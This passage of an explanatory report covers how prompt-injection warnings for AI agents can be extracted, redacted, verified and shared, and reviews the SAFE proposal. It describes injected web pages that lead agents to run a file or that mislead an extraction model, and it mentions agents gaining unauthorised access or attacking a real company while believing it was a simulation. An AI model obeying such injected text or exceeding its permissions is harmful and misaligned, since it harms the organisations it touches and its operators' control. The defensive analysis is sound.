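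For extraction, the models had to find 1,472 malicious indicators in the sandbox reports. The researchers compared them with two simple rules.

| Method | Indicators found | Harmless items included | Share of output that was correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| List every recorded item | 1,472 | 15,019 | 9% |
| List items the program created or changed | 1,472 | 2,115 | 41% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 365 | 105 | 78% |
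| GPT-5.5 | 363 | 145 | 71% |
| GLM 5.2 | 461 | 451 | 51% |

The models missed at least two-thirds of the indicators, but this is less serious than it looks because many of the missing ones were nearly identical file paths from a single behaviour. The harmless items that the models included are more worrying, because subscribers often load shared indicators straight into blocklists. Opus 4.8 included the fewest, but still more than two per report.

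The models tended to report items that looked malicious and overlook ordinary-looking ones, such as paths that the malware had changed in legitimate software folders. The same tendency would be a serious weakness with `docs.example.com/install/linux`, which looks normal.

In the second experiment, the models had to name the attack techniques that the evidence demonstrated. Opus 4.8 found 227 of 254 but added 161 that the evidence did not support. GLM 5.2 named fewer techniques, with 186 correct and 74 unsupported. On F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both misses and false claims, all three models reached 0.71 or 0.72, while Sigma, a public library of detection rules, scored 0.16. The comparison puts Sigma at a disadvantage because its rules are written for Windows event logs, so the researchers had to translate the sandbox reports before applying the rules.

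The models did better at format conversion. Every model wrote a STIX file that standard software could read and included all the techniques and indicators supplied. The models also correctly classified 19 of 21 programs as malware or as legitimate tools that the attacker had misused. They were much less reliable at linking objects, such as stating which hash belonged to which program. GPT-5.5 and GLM 5.2 found all 38 correct links but asserted 67 and 73 links in total, while Opus 4.8 asserted 48, of which 34 were correct.

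A false link passes every format check. In the warning about the manual, such a link could connect the bad file's hash to the library's genuine installer, and a recipient might then block the library. Vasan and colleagues suggest requiring a reference in each link to the finding that supports it, which would let a reviewer check the link without rereading the whole log.

These experiments used Windows malware, which leaves far more evidence, and more complex evidence, than an altered web page does. A model would therefore probably extract two addresses from one page more reliably than 33 indicators from a log with thousands of events. But an attacker can write a web page to mislead the model that reads it, and the experiments did not test this.

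### Redacting the evidence

To test redaction, Vasan and colleagues inserted an invented victim's names, email addresses, machine names and internal network addresses into published incident reports. The four reports in the final test contained 92 such identifiers, plus ten phrases that gave the victim's industry, size or region. The researchers told each model either to put the victim's privacy first or to keep the report as useful as possible.

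| Model and priority | Identifiers missed (of 92) | Other details removed | Descriptive phrases removed (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, privacy | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| GPT-5.5, privacy | 1 | 50 | 10 |
| GLM 5.2, privacy | 3 | 11 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, usefulness | 8 | 12 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5, usefulness | 10 | 21 | 3 |
| GLM 5.2, usefulness | 3 | 12 | 1 |

Opus 4.8's privacy result is excellent, though on only four reports. The hard part of the task is deciding who owns each detail, because an attacker's machine name can look exactly like a victim's. The altered manual adds a complication. `docs.example.com` belongs to a victim, but the warning would be useless without it. The first agent's log might need these changes:

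| In the agent's log | In the shared evidence |
|---|---|
| `/install/linux?version=4&from=build-7.corp.example.net` | `/install/linux?version=4` |
| The access key for the operator's proxy server | Removed |
| `/home/mlopez/payroll/setup.sh` | `setup.sh` |
| "Update the payroll system before Friday" | `software update check` |
| `files.example.org` and the file's hash | Unchanged |

Descriptive phrases are easy to overlook because no single phrase identifies anyone. Suppose 20,000 companies use the library. One in 25 handles payrolls, one in 40 is in Portugal, and one in four has between 50 and 250 employees. If these traits are independent, describing the source of a warning as "a medium-sized Portuguese payroll company" narrows it to 20,000 / (25 × 40 × 4) = 5 candidates.

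Even a hash can expose the reporter. An attacker who gives each visitor a slightly different file can look up the published hash and identify the visitor who reported it. The reporter can reduce this risk by downloading the file again from an unrelated network and comparing the hashes. If they match, the file was probably not unique to the reporter. If they differ, the reporter can leave out the hash, which would be of little use to other recipients anyway.

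Vasan and colleagues recommend written redaction policies, since a model told only to favour privacy or usefulness has no basis for weighing one against the other. For agents, a policy could always keep the attacker's hosts, file hashes and times, always remove prompts, keys and internal names, and send anything else to a person. It should also specify where the model runs, because sending an unredacted log to an outside company discloses the information the operator is trying to protect. GLM 5.2, which an organisation can run on its own hardware, had redaction results close to those of the other two models.

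### How much vendors share

Vasan and colleagues also cite a finding that 67% of security vendors analyse threats but only 17% share what they learn. The figures come from *Actively Understanding the Dynamics and Risks of the Threat Intelligence Ecosystem* (Galloway, Chang and colleagues, 2026), which traced harmless programs through the industry.

The researchers wrote a program that behaved like a disabled keylogger so that it would look suspicious. Each time it ran, it contacted a unique web address owned by the researchers and left a new copy of itself on the machine. The address encoded a description of the machine and the chain of earlier runs. The researchers submitted a differently marked version to each of 30 vendors through free submission pages. If another company later ran a copy or looked up its address, the researchers could tell which vendor it had come from.

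Twenty of the 30 submissions led to an analysis, nearly always within half an hour, but only about five led to sharing. Galloway and colleagues report this as both 17% of vendors and 16% of submissions. Their table of links between vendors lists eight vendors (27%) that passed something on, so the lower figures may use a stricter definition of sharing.

The 17% figure does not measure the share of the whole industry that cooperates. A vendor that correctly judged the program to be harmless had no reason to share it. The method also could not detect sharing if the recipient neither ran the program nor looked up the address. Paying customers may receive data that a free submission never produces.

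Vendors usually extracted the program's web address within seconds, but some took hours or days to pass it on, including one antivirus company that waited about two days. Four vendors did much of the redistribution, so a delay at one of them could hold up many others. Galloway and colleagues estimate that slow sharing lengthened the time to a block or suspension by up to 20%. They also note that a vendor can profit from delay by keeping its feed exclusive.

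### False reports about harmless sites

The same experiments also show how somebody could get a harmless site blocked, although they were not designed to test this. All nine domains were harmless, yet six lost their registrations after eight to eleven days. In one round, the submitted program was WinRAR, an ordinary file compression tool, wrapped in a kind of packing layer that malware often uses. Between 31 and 40 of the 72 engines on VirusTotal, a service that collects verdicts from many security companies, flagged it as malicious. All three domains from that round were suspended.

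A dishonest competitor could therefore submit a suspicious-looking program that contacts a rival's website, without accusing the rival of anything. The researchers deliberately used new domains with no history, so an established site such as `docs.example.com` should be harder to harm this way than the newly launched website of a small company.

The WinRAR verdicts also show that agreement among engines can be weak evidence. The engines may have copied one another or reacted independently to the same packing layer. Either way, the 40 verdicts were not 40 separate investigations, and counting copies as confirmation would mislead a recipient, as in the earlier Bayes example.

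A feed can protect itself by demanding evidence that somebody else can reproduce and by holding new reports in quarantine, meaning that it checks them before wide release. Quarantine costs time, but the feed does not have to withhold everything. The earlier loss calculation showed that a restricted visit to a safe page costs little, so the feed could immediately advise restriction and wait for confirmation before advising a block. For the altered manual, the sequence might be:

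| Time | Event | Advice to subscribers |
|---|---|---|
| 09:42 | The report arrives and passes automatic checks | Restricted visit, for one hour at most |
| 10:05 | An agent at another organisation finds the same instructions and file | Do not run the file or call the endpoint |
| 10:30 | A person reviews the evidence | The full warning, valid for a day |

By 11:40, the second agent would have the full warning. If nobody had confirmed the report, the provisional advice would have expired at 10:42.

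A malicious reporter could still flood the provisional channel. If the feed allows each reporter five unconfirmed warnings at a time, one account can impose at most 5 × 24 = 120 hours of restriction a day across all its targets. An attacker with a thousand accounts could impose 120,000 hours a day, so limits per account work only if accounts are hard to obtain.

### Votes, reputation and signatures

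HiveFence has agents vote on attack patterns that other agents have shared. This could be much faster than human review, since agents can vote within seconds. But no one seems to have published evidence that the votes separate true reports from false ones when attackers also vote.

Consider a voting system that accepts a report with 60% approval. If 20 honest agents reject a false report, an attacker needs only 30 accounts to reach 30/50, or 60%. In general, against *n* honest votes and an approval threshold *q*, the attacker needs:

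**accounts = *qn* / (1 − *q*)**

Raising the threshold to 90% would increase the number to 180, but it would also make true warnings easier to block. Three fake accounts could then block a report that 20 honest agents had approved, because 20/23 is only 87%. Honest agents that run the same model can also make the same mistakes, so a large majority is weaker evidence than it appears.

The feed's operators could instead give each verified organisation one vote and require a dated visit with each vote. This would exclude anonymous volunteers from voting, although they may have useful observations. The operators could still accept volunteers' reports and ask a verified organisation to repeat the visit.

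Reputation scores are another way to discount bad reporters. *Beyond Free Riding* (2017) compares several ways of scoring antivirus vendors that contribute threat data. Many vendors scored much lower for correctness than for volume, so a feed that rewarded volume would have overrated them. The scores also depended on what the community needed. When the researchers gave more weight to targeted malware, scores fell sharply for vendors that had contributed only DDoS malware, which floods servers with traffic.

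A simple reputation score estimates the chance that a reporter's next warning will be correct:

**reputation = (correct reports + 1) / (checked reports + 2)**

A new reporter's score starts at 50%. Ten correct reports out of ten raise it to 11/12, or 92%, and 95 out of 100 give 94%. An attacker can copy 100 well-known phishing sites from other lists to reach 99%, then submit one false report. The feed should give credit only for reports that were new when they arrived and that an independent source later confirmed. It should also require a second check before blocking a host that many agents depend on, however good the reporter's record.

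A digital signature lets recipients verify that a warning came from the holder of a particular key and that nobody has changed it since. It does not prove that the warning is true, and anyone who steals the key can sign false ones. But signatures let reporters build reputations, because an impostor without the key cannot sign as a trusted reporter. The signature should cover the warning's issue time and expiry date, so that nobody can present an old warning as new.

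Signatures also help when feeds copy one another. If each feed passes on the original signed record with its identifier, a recipient who gets the record from five feeds can count it once. This fails if a feed rewrites the warning and signs it as its own discovery. A feed's rules could forbid this, and its operator could look for violations by comparing the evidence.

### Hostile text in a report

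A warning about a prompt injection needs a copy of the injection as evidence, and that copy can also be dangerous. The fixed fields described earlier keep the copy away from the second agent's model. However, an organisation that uses a language model for extraction will expose that model to the raw page, where an attacker may have written that the page is safe or that a rival's domain is the malicious one.

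The extraction model should therefore have no tools and no access to the feed. It should return only a form, which ordinary code checks before a person or another system acts on it. The code can reject any address that does not appear in the evidence. This catches addresses the model invented, but not a rival's address that the attacker placed on the page. Somebody has to check what the address does to catch that.

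The feed can store the original page, which most subscribers never need, in a separate file that software does not open automatically, and give it to investigators on request.

### What a lookup reveals

A company that looks up `docs.example.com/install/linux` reveals that it may be about to install the library. Thousands of lookups from the same company could reveal which suppliers it uses, which competitors it is researching and what its employees ask their agents to do.

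The most private method is to download all the warnings and match addresses locally. Ten million four-byte hash prefixes would take only 40 megabytes. The full warnings would take more space, but the software could fetch just the few that match.

Sending hash prefixes to the feed's server, as Safe Browsing does, gives weaker protection. If the web had 10 trillion URLs, about 2,300 would share each four-byte prefix, so one prefix alone wouldn't identify a page. But a lookup may include prefixes for the page, its folder and its host together. If the server's owner suspects that a company is visiting a particular page, it can compute that page's prefixes and look for the combination. An unrelated URL on another host has about a one in 18 billion billion chance of matching even two of them.

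A relay run by a separate company can reduce this risk. It removes the requester's network address and forwards an encrypted query that it cannot read. The feed's operator then learns what was looked up but not who looked it up. This protection depends on the two companies not combining their records.

### Attackers who subscribe

Attackers can subscribe to an open feed, and a closed feed with thousands of members is unlikely to keep them out for long. Once they have access, they can at least check whether the feed lists their site and move the site if it does.

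Attackers can also learn how defenders find them. Galloway and colleagues searched 90 days of VirusTotal uploads for files containing the network addresses of analysis machines they had seen most often in their experiments, and found 874 such files. The two most common malware families among them used nearly identical address lists, and one family's developer credited a public list on GitHub. Malware running at a listed address can stop before doing anything suspicious.

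One antivirus vendor used an address on the public list for only 8% of its analyses, but these led to about 60% of the later analyses at other companies. An attacker who avoided that one address would have hidden from many other vendors.

The conditions field of a contextual warning creates the same problem. Other agents' operators need to know that a coding agent saw the harmful instructions in plain text, but the attacker could then hide the instructions from that kind of agent. The public warning should give only the general type of client. The client's exact settings and network address can go to a small group that has a reason to repeat the visit.

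Recipients who visit a listed site to check it can also alert the attacker. Some of the researchers' domains received more than 100 lookups a day during the first week, and an attacker who ran the domain's name server would have noticed. A feed could ask two or three members with unrelated networks to confirm a report, then share their saved copies of the site with everyone else.

Galloway and colleagues suggest that defenders use the same marked programs to find leaks. A group could give each member a slightly different decoy address and tell everyone not to visit it. A visit to a decoy would then show whose copy had leaked, but not whether the leak was deliberate.

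### Appeals and removal

A wrongly listed site can lose visitors and even have its domain suspended. In one case that Galloway and colleagues traced, the registrar publicly attributed its suspension of the domain to a blocklist entry. Owners also may not know where to complain. Plonka and colleagues found that free DNS lists often make it hard to discover why a domain is on them.

A workable appeal has several parts:

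1. The feed notifies the owner when it lists the site, using the security contact that many sites publish. For a domain the attacker evidently controls, it can skip this step.
2. The owner proves control of the site, for instance by adding a code that the feed supplies to the domain's DNS records.
3. The feed shows the owner the date, the exact page and the behaviour observed, without identifying the reporter.
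4. An agent like the one that found the problem visits the page again, from a network the owner cannot predict.
5. A person who did not approve the original warning makes the decision by a published deadline.

Attackers will appeal too, and one could remove the harmful instructions, pass the inspection and restore them an hour later. Requiring proof of control over the domain does not prevent this, because the attacker may own it. The feed's operator can keep the old record, reinspect the site at random times for several weeks, and relist it without the usual quarantine if the instructions return.

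Removal also has to reach everyone who copied the warning. If three feeds import from one another in a chain once a day, a correction may take three days to reach the last one. The original feed should publish a signed withdrawal with the warning's identifier instead of just deleting the entry, because a subscriber cannot easily tell a deleted entry from one that failed to download. Each copying feed should pass the withdrawal on, so that a gate can remove the block automatically.

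A feed's operator could publish the number of appeals, the share that succeeded and the median time to a decision. Few successful appeals may mean that the feed is accurate or that owners have given up appealing, so reviewers should also check a random sample of unchallenged entries.

### The Shared AI Findings Exchange

A separate proposal, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), would have companies report serious incidents in which their own agents cause harm. The Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition of technology companies, published a draft on 4 August 2026. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) credits the draft to contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia, Red Hat and other members.

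Members would have to report when an AI system gains unauthorised access to another organisation's system, breaches confidential information, or continues to probe a live target after its operator suspects it has no permission. They would also have to report certain near misses. According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents*, the draft specifies that "intent does not determine whether an event is reportable". Members would therefore still have to report an agent that attacked a real company because it believed it was in a simulation.

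Members would preserve prompts, records of the agent's actions, tool calls, permissions and credentials. This evidence would be valuable to investigators, but 17 of the 18 practitioners feared exposing this kind of private material. Cybersecurity Dive reports a deadline for customers in addition to the deadlines Axios lists.

| Deadline | Required action |
|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Notify affected organisations |
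| 72 hours | Notify customers of a credible data exposure |
| Four business days | Send SAFE a confidential first report |
| 30 days | Publish a preliminary factual report, where appropriate |
| 90 days | Provide an update on repairs |

These deadlines are reasonable for investigating an accident but far too long to protect the next visitor. The first agent noticed the altered manual at 09:40 on a Monday, and the second was due to visit two hours later. A SAFE report would be due on Friday, by which time most phishing sites like those Lee and colleagues tracked would be offline. The first agent's visit might not qualify for a report, because the agent did nothing unauthorised and stopped before running the file.

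SAFE would contribute later, by looking for failures that recur across many incidents. The Linux Foundation says it could publish detection rules, tests and machine-readable policies. If several companies reported that their agents had run unverified installers, for example, SAFE could publish a rule requiring gates to check hashes. That rule would protect agents from pages that nobody had reported yet, which a fast feed cannot do.

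The draft offers no safe harbour, or legal protection, to companies that disclose their own failures. It is modelled on NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, to which pilots and others report near misses in confidence. TinyFish's *flight recorders without immunity* argues that the aviation system works because reporters are immune from enforcement action and NASA removes their identities, and that SAFE lacks this infrastructure. SAFE would keep first reports confidential, which answers part of the objection, but a company's lawyers may still advise it to disclose as little as possible. Julien Soriano, an Nvidia security executive, told Axios that there had been "very little pushback". That is encouraging, although it is much easier for companies to agree with a draft than to report their own accidents.

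SAFE was still a proposal in early September 2026, when the Open Secure AI Alliance's web page *AI security has to be built in the open* listed it as a current request for comments. The alliance has more than 100 members but not OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta, according to Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026). OpenAI's and Anthropic's models caused the incidents that preceded the proposal, so the absence of those two companies would leave a large gap. Mark Weatherford, Nvidia's head of cybersecurity policy, said hundreds more companies were waiting for the Linux Foundation to vet them. He also acknowledged that members would ask whether sharing was in their own interest.

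### Private agreements and US law

Some of the missing companies already have another channel. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and capabilities specific to advanced AI. Companies can share sensitive details more freely in a small group whose members know one another than through an open feed. But the maintainers of `docs.example.com` and the operator of the second agent are not members, so they would receive a warning only if a member passed it on.

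In the United States, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from lawsuits over sharing threat indicators if they share them in the ways the act permits. They must first remove personal information that they know is not directly related to the threat. The act also gives some protection from antitrust law, which might otherwise discourage competitors from cooperating.

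This protection has become unreliable. The act lapsed on 30 September 2025. Congress revived it that November for only a few months, then extended it to 30 September 2026, so a company that wants to rely on the act now has to check whether Congress has renewed it again.

Even when the act is in force, it fits a warning about the altered manual better than it fits a SAFE report. The warning would share the address of `files.example.org` and the hash of `setup.sh`, which are ordinary threat indicators. A company's account of how its own agent broke into someone else's system contains much more than indicators, and protection for sharing that account would not extend to the break-in itself.
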